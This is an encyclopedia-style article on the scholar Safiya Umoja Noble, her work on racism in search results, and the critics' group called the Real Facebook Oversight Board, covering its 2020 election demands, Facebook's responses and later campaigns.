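# Safiya Umoja Noble, the Real Facebook Oversight Board and her other technology advocacy

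## Noble's research and Facebook's own Oversight Board before September 2020

Safiya Umoja Noble is an American internet scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), best known for her work on racism and sexism in the results of commercial search engines. On 25 September 2020 she became one of 25 members of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a pressure group of Facebook's critics with no power over the company. The group borrowed its name from the Oversight Board, which Facebook created and funds to review its content moderation, and which can overrule the company. Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or leave up what users and advertisers post.

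### Noble and *Algorithms of Oppression*

Noble grew up in Fresno, California, and studied sociology at the state university there. She then worked for more than a decade in advertising, marketing and public relations, so she already knew how companies buy attention when she came to search engines. She later earned a master's degree and a doctorate in library and information science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, finishing in 2012 with a dissertation called *Searching for Black Girls*. UCLA hired her in 2014 and gave her tenure in 2018, the year New York University Press published her book *Algorithms of Oppression*. She won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2021. She now holds an endowed chair in the social sciences, according to UCLA's *Safiya U. Noble*, and her website, Safiya U. Noble, lists an honorary doctorate from Leiden University in 2026.

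The book grew out of a Google search for "black girls" that Noble made in 2011. The first page of results included pornography, though she had not asked for it. Google's general defence was that responsibility lay with the people who publish web pages and the people who search for them. Noble rejected this defence. Google ranked the pages and made its money by selling advertising around the ranking. Through AdWords, its advertising system, advertisers could pay for places above the links that the algorithm had selected. Google was therefore willing to intervene in the results page for money, but it declined to have people remove degrading material from the first page unless it was unlawful. Noble compared the results with those for "white girls" and argued that the ranking treated whiteness as the norm. She argued that nobody at Google needed to intend this, because demeaning ideas about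 Black women circulate widely and make money, and a system built around advertising will rank them highly unless somebody intervenes.

Noble doubted that hiring more women and minority engineers would solve the problem. She called on US regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to limit racist and homophobic material online.

An early criticism came in February 2018 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, which said that a search suggested by the book's blurb did not produce the results Noble described. Alexander Magoun, the institute's outreach historian, later admitted that he had not read the book, and apologised. His apology addressed his conduct more than the criticism itself. Google had changed its algorithm by then, and a search for "black girls" no longer brought up the same first page. The change does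 not disprove Noble's 2011 observation, and it arguably helps her case, since Google evidently could change the ranking. But it shows a weakness in arguing from single searches, because Google's private system keeps changing and a reader cannot repeat an earlier search.

Noble also searched for "black on white crimes" and found white supremacist sources among the results. She argued that such material had fuelled Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. Anyone could have checked the ranking at the time, but its effect on Roof is an inference.

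The argument applies fairly directly to social media, because Facebook also sells advertising and uses software to decide what people see. If anything, the case is stronger there, because a social network, unlike a search engine, shows people material they never asked for. Critics use the term "algorithmic amplification" for the extra reach a post gets when a platform's ranking software shows it to more people. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) discussed a finding by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that Facebook's "Related Pages" feature could lead users of white supremacist pages to similar pages. Facebook replied that it already considered a page's history of rule-breaking before recommending it, but the auditors urged it to look further.

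### How the Oversight Board worked

Facebook responded to years of complaints about moderation by building something like a court. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, suggested the idea in an interview in April 2018, and in November he announced that an independent body would exist by the end of 2019. For *The Facebook Oversight Board*, the law professor Kate Klonick followed the team that designed it, without taking money from the company. She thought the motives might range from goodwill to public relations to having someone else to blame for unpopular decisions. She also saw an underlying commercial interest, since people who trust a platform stay on it and look at advertisements.

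Dependence on Facebook's money was the obvious threat to the board's independence, so Facebook made an irrevocable grant of $130 million to a trust, enough to fund the board for about six years. The trustees can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision on content. But Facebook appoints the individual trustees, and most changes to the bylaws need its consent.

Facebook also played a large part in choosing the members, leading the recruitment of four co-chairs and then working with them to pick 16 more. The Oversight Board described this process when it announced all 20 members in May 2020. They included a former prime minister of Denmark, a Yemeni winner of the Nobel Peace Prize and a former editor of the *Guardian*.

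If Facebook removed a user's photograph, the user first had to exhaust the company's own appeals. Facebook then issued a reference number, and the user had 15 days to take the case to the Oversight Board, according to Facebook's announcement of the bylaws, *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board* (Harris, 2020). On the board's website, the user could explain why Facebook was wrong and why the case mattered to others. Staff sorted the submissions, and a committee of five members chose by majority vote which to hear. One of the co-chairs said the board would hear "very few" of them (Axios, *Facebook Oversight Board begins hearing appeals*, 2020). A panel of five, including at least one member from the region concerned, then considered the written file in private and voted. Its draft went to the whole board, and if a majority refused to approve it, a new panel heard the case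 again. Once the board published a ruling, Facebook had seven days to carry it out. The board set a 90-day limit for the whole process, including Facebook's action on the ruling.

Facebook had an advantage over people who appealed to the board. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* pointed out that they had no right to see the policy rationale Facebook gave the board for the removal. The board could ask Facebook for more information, such as how far a post had spread, but the company could refuse.

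A ruling by the board bound Facebook only on the post in question, and only if compliance was legal. Facebook could decide whether to treat identical posts in similar contexts the same way. Jamal Greene, a board member, told reporters that members expected Facebook to regard rulings as binding on similar content, but the bylaws didn't let the board require this. The board could also recommend policy changes, such as broadening a hate speech rule it thought was too narrow. Facebook had to respond publicly within 30 days but could refuse. Klonick thought this duty to respond might put real pressure on Facebook over time, but it was a limited power given that the problem involved millions of posts.

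The tightest limit at launch was on user appeals, which could cover only the removal of individual organic posts, meaning posts that nobody had paid to promote. On a January 2020 press call, recorded in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), Fay Johnson, the company's product manager for the project, attributed this limit to the way the existing moderation system worked and to Facebook's commitment to free expression. She said appeals over other people's posts, or over whole groups and pages, were more complex and needed more time to build. The engineering explanation is plausible, but the charter Facebook published in September 2019 had seemed to cover posts left up as well as posts taken down, and the bylaws narrowed that scope.

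Facebook could refer more kinds of cases to the board than users could, including advertisements, groups, pages and posts it had left up. A user who thought that a racist post should come down therefore depended on Facebook to refer its own decision to the board. Users also could not challenge a demotion. In October 2020 Facebook reduced the distribution of a *New York Post* article without removing it, and a spokeswoman confirmed in Fox Business' *Facebook users can now appeal censorship decisions to oversight board* that users could not appeal that decision. Users could not contest posts left up until April 2021, as De Chant (2021) reported in *Facebook users can now petition company's oversight board to remove content*.

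The launch of Facebook's Oversight Board slipped repeatedly, and the advocacy group Accountable Tech kept a timeline of the missed dates in *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020). In July 2020 the board announced that it would not be operating until "late Fall", according to Engadget (2020). In Business Recorder's *Facebook's Oversight Board plans to launch just before U.S. election*, a board spokesman attributed part of the delay to the pandemic. In TheWrap's *Facebook Oversight Board Will Launch by Mid-October*, Facebook described finishing the case software and training the members.

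Appeals opened on 22 October, 12 days before the presidential election of 3 November. The board had up to 90 days to decide a case, so one that arrived that day could have run until 20 January 2021. Only Facebook could start an emergency review, which might in principle have produced a ruling within days but could take up to 30, until 21 November. Facebook had already said in September that election cases were unlikely to be decided in time, and the board described itself as unsuited to responding to content in real time.

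### The summer of 2020

While the Oversight Board prepared to start work, Facebook kept making the decisions its critics most wanted overturned. In May 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, President Donald Trump posted "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", a phrase a Florida police chief had used in the 1960s about lethal force against alleged looters. Twitter marked the post as a breach of its rule against glorifying violence. Facebook left it unmarked, saying that its rule on incitement allowed warnings about state action. Murphy and Cacace thought this reading was wrong even on its own terms, because police have no authority to shoot people at random for looting. Some Facebook employees staged a virtual walkout. Also in May, Facebook left up posts in which Trump called official mail voting in Michigan and Nevada illegal, treating them as permissible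 accusations against state officials.

On 17 June three civil rights groups, the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color Of Change, joined three other organisations in asking large companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, started from a premise close to Noble's, that advertising revenue shapes what a platform tolerates. In the launch statement, Common Sense Media's *ADL, NAACP, Sleeping Giants, Common Sense, Free Press, and Color of Change* (2020), the groups demanded that Facebook stop earning money from hateful content and do more for the people targeted by it. They also wanted a senior executive with civil rights expertise and regular independent audits, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *More than 1,000 companies pause advertising on Facebook*. More than 900 companies had joined by 8 July, the Los Angeles Times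 (2020) reported, and the total later passed 1,000.

That same day Facebook's own auditors published their final report. Laura Murphy, a civil liberties advocate, and Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer, had spent two years examining the company with its cooperation. They credited it with real changes. Under a legal settlement in 2019, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. It had widened its rules against voter suppression. Of the hate speech it removed, its software now found 89 per cent before any user reported it, up from 65 per cent a year earlier. That figure leaves out hate speech Facebook never found.

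Murphy and Cacace contrasted this with Facebook's exemption of politicians from fact-checking and its decisions on the Trump posts, which they feared would invite other politicians to mislead voters. They had objected strongly, but the company did not let them speak to the decision-makers until the decisions had been made. Civil rights leaders who met Zuckerberg the day before publication doubted that Facebook would ever carry out the recommendations.

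In late August a police officer in Kenosha, Wisconsin, shot Jacob Blake, a Black man, and protests followed. A Facebook page called Kenosha Guard advertised an event that urged people to come armed. Users flagged the event at least 455 times, according to an internal report that BuzzFeed News obtained. That was 66 per cent of all reports about events that day, and the next most-reported event had 18. Four moderators cleared it, as did automated reviews. On the night of 25 August a 17-year-old with a rifle shot two protesters dead (a jury acquitted him in 2021, after he pleaded self-defence). Facebook removed the page and the event several hours later.

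Zuckerberg called the failure "an operational mistake". He told staff that the page broke a rule against militias that Facebook had introduced only that month, but that the complaints had gone to contractors who did not know how such groups operate. Fortune (2020) reported that he also said Facebook had found no evidence that the gunman followed the page, so the case is better evidence that enforcement failed than that a post caused a killing. Even if the Oversight Board had already been open for appeals, it would have been little help to the people who sent those 455 reports, because they needed an answer the same day and users could not appeal Facebook's decision to leave an event up.

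## How the critics' group was set up and what Noble's membership involved

Critics of Facebook set up the Real Facebook Oversight Board because they were impatient with the official board's timetable. On 24 September 2020 Facebook said that its Oversight Board would open in October, and the critics announced their own group the next day. They argued that a body with 90 days to decide a case could do nothing about an election in November. They also warned, a month after the shootings in Kenosha, that private militias were using Facebook to organise protests at polling stations.

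The group's founders told reporters they wanted to warn about Facebook's role in the election, according to CBS News' *Facebook critics to launch rival, independent "oversight board"*.

### Founder, money and members

Carole Cadwalladr, a British journalist at the *Guardian* and the *Observer*, led the project. In 2018 she had exposed how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used Facebook users' data to target voters. She later founded The Citizens, the UK advocacy organisation that set up the critics' group and still runs it. The Citizens is a non-profit company that began with around 80 volunteers, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects. The volunteers included journalists, lawyers, data scientists, film-makers and people from advertising, and their skills shaped how the group worked.

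Avery and Liberatore, reporting the launch for MailOnline, wrote that The Citizens was funded by small donations through Patreon and GoFundMe, an award from the Stieg Larsson foundation, and Luminate, a foundation that came out of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists two Luminate grants to The Citizens in 2020, of $150,000 and $300,000. It is unclear how much of this went to the critics' group rather than The Citizens' other work. Even the full $450,000 would be about a third of one per cent of the $130 million behind Facebook's own board.

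The group announced 25 members, according to Rappler's *Maria Ressa, experts launch Real Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), though Avery and Liberatore wrote of "some two dozen". The academics included Noble and Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* attacks the business of collecting personal data to predict and influence behaviour. Derrick Johnson of the NAACP, Rashad Robinson of Color Of Change and Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League had all backed that summer's Stop Hate for Profit boycott, so the new group was partly a continuation of it.

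The politicians included Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, and Damian Collins, a Conservative member of the British parliament. Roger McNamee was an early investor in Facebook, and Yael Eisenstat, a former CIA officer, had run the company's work on election integrity in political advertising. Maria Ressa, who runs the Philippine news site Rappler, joined three months after a court in Manila convicted her of libel. Another member, Reed Galen, co-founded the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives. The Washington Times (2021) later called the group left-leaning, which is a fair description of most of the American members but a poor one of Galen and Collins.

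Cadwalladr told CBS News that Facebook had not asked anybody "loudly critical" of the company to sit on its own board. The Citizens recruited almost only such critics for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, so neither body was a neutral cross-section of opinion about Facebook.

### Publicity as a method

Axios obtained a document that set out the group's plan, apparently a pitch deck, and reported on it in *Facebook critics take on its Oversight Board*. The document dismissed the official board as a "corporate whitewashing exercise". It promised stunts, viral videos, celebrity endorsements and careful handling of the press, and offered The Citizens as a public relations team and creative agency for democracy.

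The official board was to consider single posts in private. The critics instead planned weekly public meetings, streamed on Facebook Live, about categories of harm such as political advertising or events that encouraged militias to intimidate voters. Axios thought the meetings looked more like media events than deliberations. The group had scheduled the first for 1 October, with the technology journalist Kara Swisher as host, but held it a day early. VICE's *An Outside Oversight Group Is Forcing Facebook to Get Its Shit Together* likewise described it as a press conference, at which members criticised Facebook and made three demands about the coming election.

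This was a reasonable choice for a group with no formal power, because Facebook depends on advertisers, and advertisers dislike bad publicity. But the group couldn't get the internal evidence behind a moderation decision through a press conference, while the official board could at least request it.

The group continued after the election and followed the plan in the deck. The Citizens' *The Real Facebook Oversight Board* describes a series of "Quarterly Harms Reports", at least some of them timed to coincide with Facebook's financial results, when investors and business reporters are already paying attention. In July 2021 campaigners left body bags at Facebook's headquarters to accompany a report on false claims about COVID-19. That October they put a melting ice sculpture at the US Capitol for a report on climate misinformation.

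The group also held what it called emergency sessions, where people with direct experience of Facebook's effects could speak. One of them, The Citizens' *Facebook Content Moderation in Africa* (2022), examined allegations of low pay and widespread trauma among the people who moderated Facebook's content in Africa. In January 2025 the group still had a spokesperson, Ben Wyskida, who said in Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025) that all members of the official board should resign.

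### The dispute over legitimacy

Facebook publicly dismissed the group. Its spokesman Jeffrey Gelman said the members were "mostly longtime critics creating a new channel for existing criticisms", whereas the official board would provide binding and independent oversight. His description of the members was accurate, but it did not address whether their criticisms were right.

Brent Harris, the Facebook director who had announced the official board's bylaws, privately contacted three people involved in funding the critics. According to VICE News' *Facebook Just Forced Its Most Powerful Critics Offline*, he told them they were undermining Facebook's own effort and helping conservative opponents of the official board. This suggests Facebook took the group more seriously than its public statements implied.

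Zuboff told Computer Weekly, in *Facebook critics launch 'Real Facebook Oversight Board'*, that many of the official board's members were "fine people", but that it was "fundamentally illegitimate" for a corporation to construct and fund its own overseer. She said this could happen only because the laws and public institutions that ought to supervise Facebook did not yet exist. On this view, better members or a larger trust would not solve the problem. By the same reasoning, the critics could press for public oversight but not provide it, since no legislature or electorate had appointed them either.

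Kate Klonick, a law professor who had followed the official board's creation, was more hopeful about it. In The Markup's *Watching Over the Facebook Oversight Board* (2021), she said that its members had staked their reputations on the institution and would not become "patsies for Facebook". The board had just issued its first five rulings, four of which overturned Facebook's decisions. Those are decent early evidence that the members were willing to rule against the company, but they don't answer Zuboff's objection, since an overseer can act independently and still owe its existence to the company it oversees.

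The interviewer, Julia Angwin, then asked Klonick about the critics' complaint that the official board's powers were too narrow. Klonick replied that the underlying problem was hard for anybody, because no worldwide rule could sort every quotation from a Nazi into praise or criticism, and software often could not distinguish the two. She hoped that published rulings would at least help people understand the trade-offs.

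Members of the official board were friendlier to the critics than Facebook was. Alan Rusbridger, a board member and former *Guardian* editor, welcomed the new group and said that if both bodies drew attention to what Facebook was doing wrong, "that can only be good". Martin Tisné, managing director of Luminate, the critics' funder, hoped they would strengthen the official board's position and push it to do more. Luminate seems to have wanted the group to put useful pressure on the official board, while the pitch deck presented that board as a sham and Zuboff thought it should not exist.

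In practice the critics did deal with the official board. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company asked the board to review the decision, and the board invited public comments. The critics submitted one urging it to keep Trump off the platform. *What Do the Available Public Comments About the Trump Ban Actually Say?* (Lemert, 2021) includes it among 18 submissions, out of more than 9,000, that their writers had made public. Asking the board for a particular ruling was a little awkward for a group that disputed its right to rule, though staying silent would have left the argument to others.

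The name was a provocation, since "Real" implied that the official board was fake. It could also mislead, because many people called the official body the "Facebook Oversight Board", and someone who saw the critics' version without context might have thought it had authority. Two months after the launch, CJR's *Facebook's Supreme Court starts to hear its first cases* (2020) called the group a "copycat board", but said the campaign was having some success because the official board's limitations were real.

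### The removal of the website

The group also lost its website because of its name. On the night of 7 October 2020 SupportNation, the company hosting the site, took it offline without warning. The company told Cadwalladr that Facebook had complained of "phishing", tricking people into clicking malicious links or handing over personal information. Gonzales's *Real Facebook Oversight Board website down after trademark claims* described the complaint as one of impersonating Facebook, which is how many phishing sites work. The group had already lost another web address after Facebook told the host that the site infringed its trademark.

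Facebook denied responsibility for the October removal. A spokesperson told VICE News that an outside vendor had automatically flagged the site because its address contained the word "facebook", and had acted without consulting the company. After the site went down, SupportNation received a message from what looked like a Facebook email address, saying that the trademark notices had gone out "in error". Facebook said the address was a generic one that the vendor used.

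Facebook's explanation is plausible, because large companies do hire contractors to search for fraudulent sites that use their names, and such searches catch innocent ones. If it is right, a contractor made the complaint, and no executive needed to order it. Facebook would still be responsible for what its contractor did in its name. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, joked in an online reply to Cadwalladr that the company's defences against fake things had caught the group's "fake thing". Cadwalladr saw the removal and Harris's approaches to the funders as a pattern of attempts to undermine the group. A spokesman for the official board said that the board had played no part in the removal and did not think the removal was constructive.

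The practical damage was small. The Citizens moved the material to its own website, and by late October both lost addresses redirected there, as Rappler reported. The episode also brought the group the kind of attention it had promised in its pitch deck.

### The record of Noble's participation

Noble was a member from the start. Avery and Liberatore named her in their launch report, and Computer Weekly named her after the first meeting, but neither article quoted her.

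There is little evidence of what Noble did as a member. In their coverage of the first meeting and its demands, VICE and Computer Weekly between them quoted six other members: Greenblatt, Johnson, McNamee, Robinson, Zuboff and Jessica Gonzalez of Free Press, another of the organisations behind the advertising boycott. Noble may have attended, or even spoken, without being quoted. After the election, Rappler's *Real Facebook Oversight Board slams Facebook for 'amplifying' Trump poll fraud claims* quoted Gonzalez as a member.

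Noble's own website, Safiya U. Noble, lists "Real Facebook Oversight Board" among her media appearances, which is the best sign that she did more than lend her name. The entry has no date or description, but it directly follows a public service advertisement about voting that she made with Levi's in 2020. She therefore probably took part in at least one of the group's events or recordings, most likely around the time of the election, though what she said there is unknown.

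The Washington Times named Greenblatt and the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe as signatories of the group's February 2021 letter about Trump, but did not print a full list. Whether Noble signed is unconfirmed.

At some point The Citizens stopped listing Noble as a member. The member list on its website has 32 names, including Zuboff and Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton sociologist who, like Noble, studies race and technology, but Noble is not on it. The list is undated, but it describes Ressa as a winner of the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, so someone edited it after October 2021. The newest report on the page is from July 2023, and applications for that summer's internships are marked as closed. Mid-2023 is therefore a reasonable estimate for the page as a whole, though parts of the list may be older.

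Noble's absence from the later list does not show that she resigned. Greenblatt and Galen, both members in 2020, are also absent, and Greenblatt was still signing the group's letters in February 2021. The later list also includes people from Kenya, Myanmar and South Africa, because the group had turned to Facebook's effects outside the United States. Noble might have left over a disagreement, gradually stopped taking part after the election, or been left off when The Citizens rebuilt the page. Neither she nor The Citizens appears to have explained her absence publicly.

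In her current biography, Noble mentions that she sits on the board of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps people vulnerable to online harassment, and that she advises several civil and human rights organisations, but she does not name the critics' group. Firm evidence of her membership therefore covers only the first days after the group's launch in September 2020. How long she remained a member, the terms on which she joined and whether she was paid are undocumented.

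Noble also made no known statement about the group or its demands, and there is no evidence that she helped write them. Her book had called for federal regulation, which goes much further than the three election measures the group put to Facebook. She may well have supported those measures, but they are on record only as the group's demands.

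## The group's demands on elections and hate speech, and what Facebook did

The Real Facebook Oversight Board made three demands of Facebook at its first press conference, on 30 September 2020, five weeks before the presidential election. It wanted Facebook to remove posts that incited violence, whoever wrote them, and to ban all advertisements that mentioned the presidential result until one candidate became president-elect and the other conceded. It also wanted Facebook to label organic posts about the result "untrue and premature" until then.

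Jessica Gonzalez of Free Press, a member of the group, told Computer Weekly that the list was so precise because Facebook would respond to vague demands by claiming it was already meeting them. Facebook more or less made that claim anyway when it answered the group in Good Morning America's *Critics call for Facebook to protect democracy with 3 urgent steps*, pointing to labels and advertising rules it had already announced.

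### Posts that incite violence

Facebook's stated policy already included the rule the group wanted. In June 2020 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would sometimes leave up "newsworthy" posts that broke its rules, with a label attached, but not posts that might lead to violence or stop people from voting. "We're going to take that content down no matter who says it," he said, according to Axios' *Facebook to label newsworthy posts that otherwise break its rules* (2020).

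The group accused Facebook of failing to enforce its own rules. Its main example was a Trump campaign advertisement in which Donald Trump Jr. called for an "army" of supporters to protect ballots. Members had complained about the advertisement, but it was still running on the day of the press conference. Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League also cited the Kenosha militia page. Facebook did not comment on the accusation, Good Morning America reported.

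The advertisement was a harder case than the group suggested, because campaigns often use military language about volunteers. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, had described the wording as metaphorical, according to a reporter's question in Facebook's *October 7 2020 Press Call Transcript* (2020). On that call, Facebook tightened its rule and said it would remove calls to watch the polls if they used militarised language or suggested that the aim was to intimidate voters or officials. Monika Bickert, who ran content policy, said "army" and "battle" would count, but a phrase like "join our ranks" was trickier. Facebook would remove the Trump Jr. video if anybody posted it again, but it would not apply the new rule to posts already on the site, so the group's example could stay up.

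Bickert said her own team would generally make these decisions. That was a sensible response to the failure in Kenosha, where the complaints had gone to contractors.

She credited civil rights auditors and other advocates with helping Facebook understand the problem, and a colleague said the company had been discussing it with experts for months. Nobody on the call mentioned the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Some of its members may still have influenced Facebook through their own organisations, since Derrick Johnson said the NAACP had held many conversations with the company.

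### Advertisements about the result

Facebook had restricted election advertising twice before the group made its demands. On 3 September, it announced in *New Steps to Protect the US Elections* (2020) that it would accept no new political advertisements in the week before the election. On 23 September, two days before the group's launch, it barred advertisements that claimed victory before the results were in, NDTV reported. Campaigns could still run advertisements making other claims about the result while officials were counting votes, and the group wanted to stop all such advertising.

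A few hours after the press conference, Rob Leathern, a Facebook product director, announced that the company would also reject advertisements that sought to "delegitimize the outcome of an election". His two examples, according to The Hill's *Facebook to reject ads that seek to delegitimize election, voting methods*, were calling a method of voting inherently fraudulent and using isolated cases of fraud to discredit a result. The group tweeted, "Day 1: Our first victory." VICE reported the tweet but cautioned that the timing might be a coincidence.

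The claim of victory was weak. Leathern presented the change as a clarification of recent policy, and a large company is unlikely to have drafted it in an afternoon. Another obvious prompt was the previous night's debate with Joe Biden, in which Trump had raised the prospect of mass postal-vote fraud. AP's *Facebook tightens political ad bans as US election nears* (2020) made this connection. Facebook also had not granted the demand, since an advertisement that accurately reported Biden's lead in a state would have broken the group's proposed rule but not Facebook's.

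A week later, the group had a better case for having influenced Facebook. On 7 October the company announced that it would stop running all US advertisements about politics, elections and social issues once the polls closed. This covered almost everything the group had asked for and much more, including advertisements about issues such as immigration that never mentioned the election. On the press call, a *New York Times* reporter pointed out that Facebook had presented its September measures as the last, and asked what had changed. Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, replied that the company was still planning for different scenarios. His answer does not rule out outside pressure, though the group was only one of many sources of it.

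The pause began on 4 November. Facebook had told advertisers to expect it to last about a week, but on 11 November it told them to expect another month. Bolden (2020), in *Facebook's election advertising restrictions*, searched the company's public archive of advertisements and found no active ones classified as political. However, Facebook sometimes misclassified political advertisements, so the search could have missed some.

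### Labels on ordinary posts

Under the September rules, Facebook attached an "informational label" to posts that tried to delegitimise the election or discussed whether voting methods were legitimate. If a candidate claimed victory too early, a label would direct people to the official results. The group wanted more direct labels, because these gave information about the election without calling a post false.

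Facebook did not adopt the group's wording. In *Preparing for Election Day* (Rosen, 2020), the company promised that if a candidate declared victory early, it would show more specific notices that counting was still in progress and nobody had won. Once major news outlets had named a winner, Facebook would display that name, even if the other candidate contested the result.

Suppose that on 5 November 2020, with the polls closed and no winner yet, one person accurately reports Pennsylvania's running count and another falsely claims that officials there invented thousands of votes and changed the result. The table shows how the two sets of rules differ by applying them to both claims, first as organic posts and then as advertisements. The Facebook column draws on the summary of election rules that the company published that autumn (Facebook, 2020).

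| | The group's demands | Facebook's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate count, organic post | Label "untrue and premature" | Leave up, perhaps with a link to voting information |
| False fraud claim, organic post | Label "untrue and premature" | Add a label with general facts about voting; reduce its reach if a fact-checker rates it false, unless a politician wrote it |
| Accurate count, advertisement | Ban | Suspend, along with all other political advertisements |
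| False fraud claim, advertisement | Ban | Ban under the rule of 30 September; the suspension also applies |

For advertisements, the group's proposed rules and Facebook's ended up nearly the same. For unpaid posts, the group's label would have marked an accurate count as untrue. VICE and Computer Weekly both reported that the demand covered all posts about the result, though the group may have meant only claims about who had won. Moderators can apply a uniform label within minutes, without judging each post or seeming to favour a party. A notice reading "no winner yet" would have kept that advantage without marking true reports as false.

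The end date was a bigger problem. News organisations declared Biden the winner on 7 November, but Trump refused to concede and was still posting "I won the Election!" more than a week later. As VICE and Computer Weekly reported the demand, Facebook would have had to keep labelling "Biden has won" as untrue until Trump conceded, which would have let the losing candidate control how long the rule lasted. Good Morning America's version of the labelling demand required only a declared winner, which would have avoided this problem, so the group may have explained its threshold loosely. Facebook's reliance on news outlets was the better design.

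### The labels on Trump's posts

Within hours of the polls closing, Trump wrote two posts that Facebook labelled. In one he announced "a big WIN", and Facebook added a note that votes were still being counted, according to Good Morning America's *Twitter and Facebook slap labels on Trump's misleading election posts*. In the other he complained that votes were cast after the polls had closed, and Facebook noted only that final results might differ from early counts. VICE reported that users could dismiss this second label with a click and that 12,000 of them shared the post.

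That week the Real Facebook Oversight Board called the labels "grossly inadequate" and accused Facebook of "dangerously amplifying" false claims of fraud. It pointed to a post about "surprise ballot dumps" that users had shared nearly 60,000 times and another about groups "stealing the election" that they had shared 24,000 times, Rappler reported. Twitter had stopped people from liking or retweeting some of Trump's posts, but Facebook still let users like and share them. Gonzalez asked the company to remove calls for violence and stop amplifying them.

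Labelled posts were shared widely, but the sharing figures do not show how widely they would have been shared without labels. A Facebook data scientist told colleagues that the labels reduced resharing by about 8 per cent, according to internal discussions quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Knows That Adding Labels To Trump’s False Claims Does Little*. If that average held for the post with 60,000 shares, it would have had roughly 65,000 without a label. The group was therefore right that the labels did little, but wrong to suggest on Twitter that a label was itself "actively amplifying" a false claim.

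Media Matters' *Facebook keeps touting its labels* later suggested something similar. The campaign group counted 506 labelled Trump posts and found that they drew more than twice as many interactions as his average post. But Facebook was labelling posts about a disputed election, and these would probably have been among his most popular even without labels.

These numbers weaken the case for the group's September demand, which also relied on a label. A blunt "untrue" might have discouraged more people from sharing than Facebook's polite notes did, but nobody has tested this. Facebook already had a stronger tool, which was to show posts to fewer people once a fact-checker had rated them false. In 2017 it claimed that this reduced their spread by 80 per cent. But it could not use this tool on the account that mattered most, because it exempted politicians from fact-checking.

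### The Oversight Board's first rulings and Trump's return

In January 2021 the group called the official Oversight Board's first rulings, which restored four of five posts, a "troubling precedent for human rights". A post from Myanmar, which said something was wrong with the psychology of Muslim men, best illustrates the critics' concern. Facebook had failed to control hate speech against Muslims there, with terrible consequences. The official board commissioned a new translation and decided that the post could be read as commentary on how Muslims had reacted to events in France and China.

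The free-expression case is stronger for the other three. One user had posted a quotation attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels as a comment on Trump, and Facebook had treated it as support for Goebbels. Another had criticised the French government for withholding a supposed cure for COVID-19. The last post showed nipples to explain the symptoms of breast cancer, and Facebook had already admitted its mistake. Strict moderation had silenced people who were criticising the powerful or sharing health information, and their human rights are also at stake.

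The official board was then reviewing only removals, so one shouldn't read much into the four restorations. In *People Want Real Change From Facebook. Its ‘Supreme Court’ Isn’t Delivering*, Bensinger (2021) was more troubled that the board had issued only five rulings from more than 150,000 submissions, and that almost four months passed before the posts returned. In *Facebook Oversight Board Makes First Decisions, But System Remains Flawed*, the digital rights organisation Access Now thought the rulings might be "a promising start".

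Trump's suspension was the case that mattered most to the group. In its public comment to the official board, the group warned that letting him back would be an "invitation to violence, hate and disinformation". In May 2021 the official board upheld the suspension but criticised it for being open-ended and gave Facebook six months to reconsider (Putterman, 2021, *What the Oversight Board’s action on Trump’s ban means for fact-checking*). Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

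Meta, as the company was by then called, let Trump return in early 2023 after his fixed-term penalty ran out. It argued that the public should be able to hear from politicians, and promised heavier penalties if he broke the rules again. The group replied that the decision showed there were no real consequences for inciting an insurrection. On The Citizens' website, it called the original ban "just disinformation delayed". The official board's objection to an indefinite penalty was still reasonable, since Facebook's published rules did not provide for one.

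### The group's later demands

By 2022 the critics had moved on from individual posts to how the platform worked. They wanted Facebook to change its ranking software to favour credible news and demote hate and disinformation. They also asked it to spend adequately on moderation in languages other than English and to give independent researchers access. The ranking demand resembles the argument of Noble's book, but nothing connects her to that demand.

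These demands were better than those of 2020. Facebook's own data had shown that a label achieves little once the software is already spreading a post, and researchers with access could have checked such figures. But the group did not say who would decide which news was credible, and that is the hardest part of the ranking demand.

The group's regular reports on Facebook's harms contained specific claims that others could check. In January 2022, with the campaign group Avaaz, it warned that Brazil risked an event like the attack on the US Capitol after its October election. Supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. The warning was sound, though the attack doesn't by itself show how much Facebook contributed.

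For the 2024 elections, the group asked platforms to label AI-generated political content and ban deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio) from political advertisements. It also wanted platforms to hold politicians to the same rules as everyone else, much as it had in 2020. More than 200 organisations, researchers and journalists joined it in a letter to technology executives that April, according to The Citizens' *Protect Global Elections*.

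### Where Meta and the group stand in 2026

In January 2025 Meta moved in the opposite direction, announcing that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write short corrections and rate one another's. It also relaxed its hate speech rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. That month Ben Wyskida called for the official board's members to resign. In remarks that The Citizens reposted, he argued that they had been "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized".

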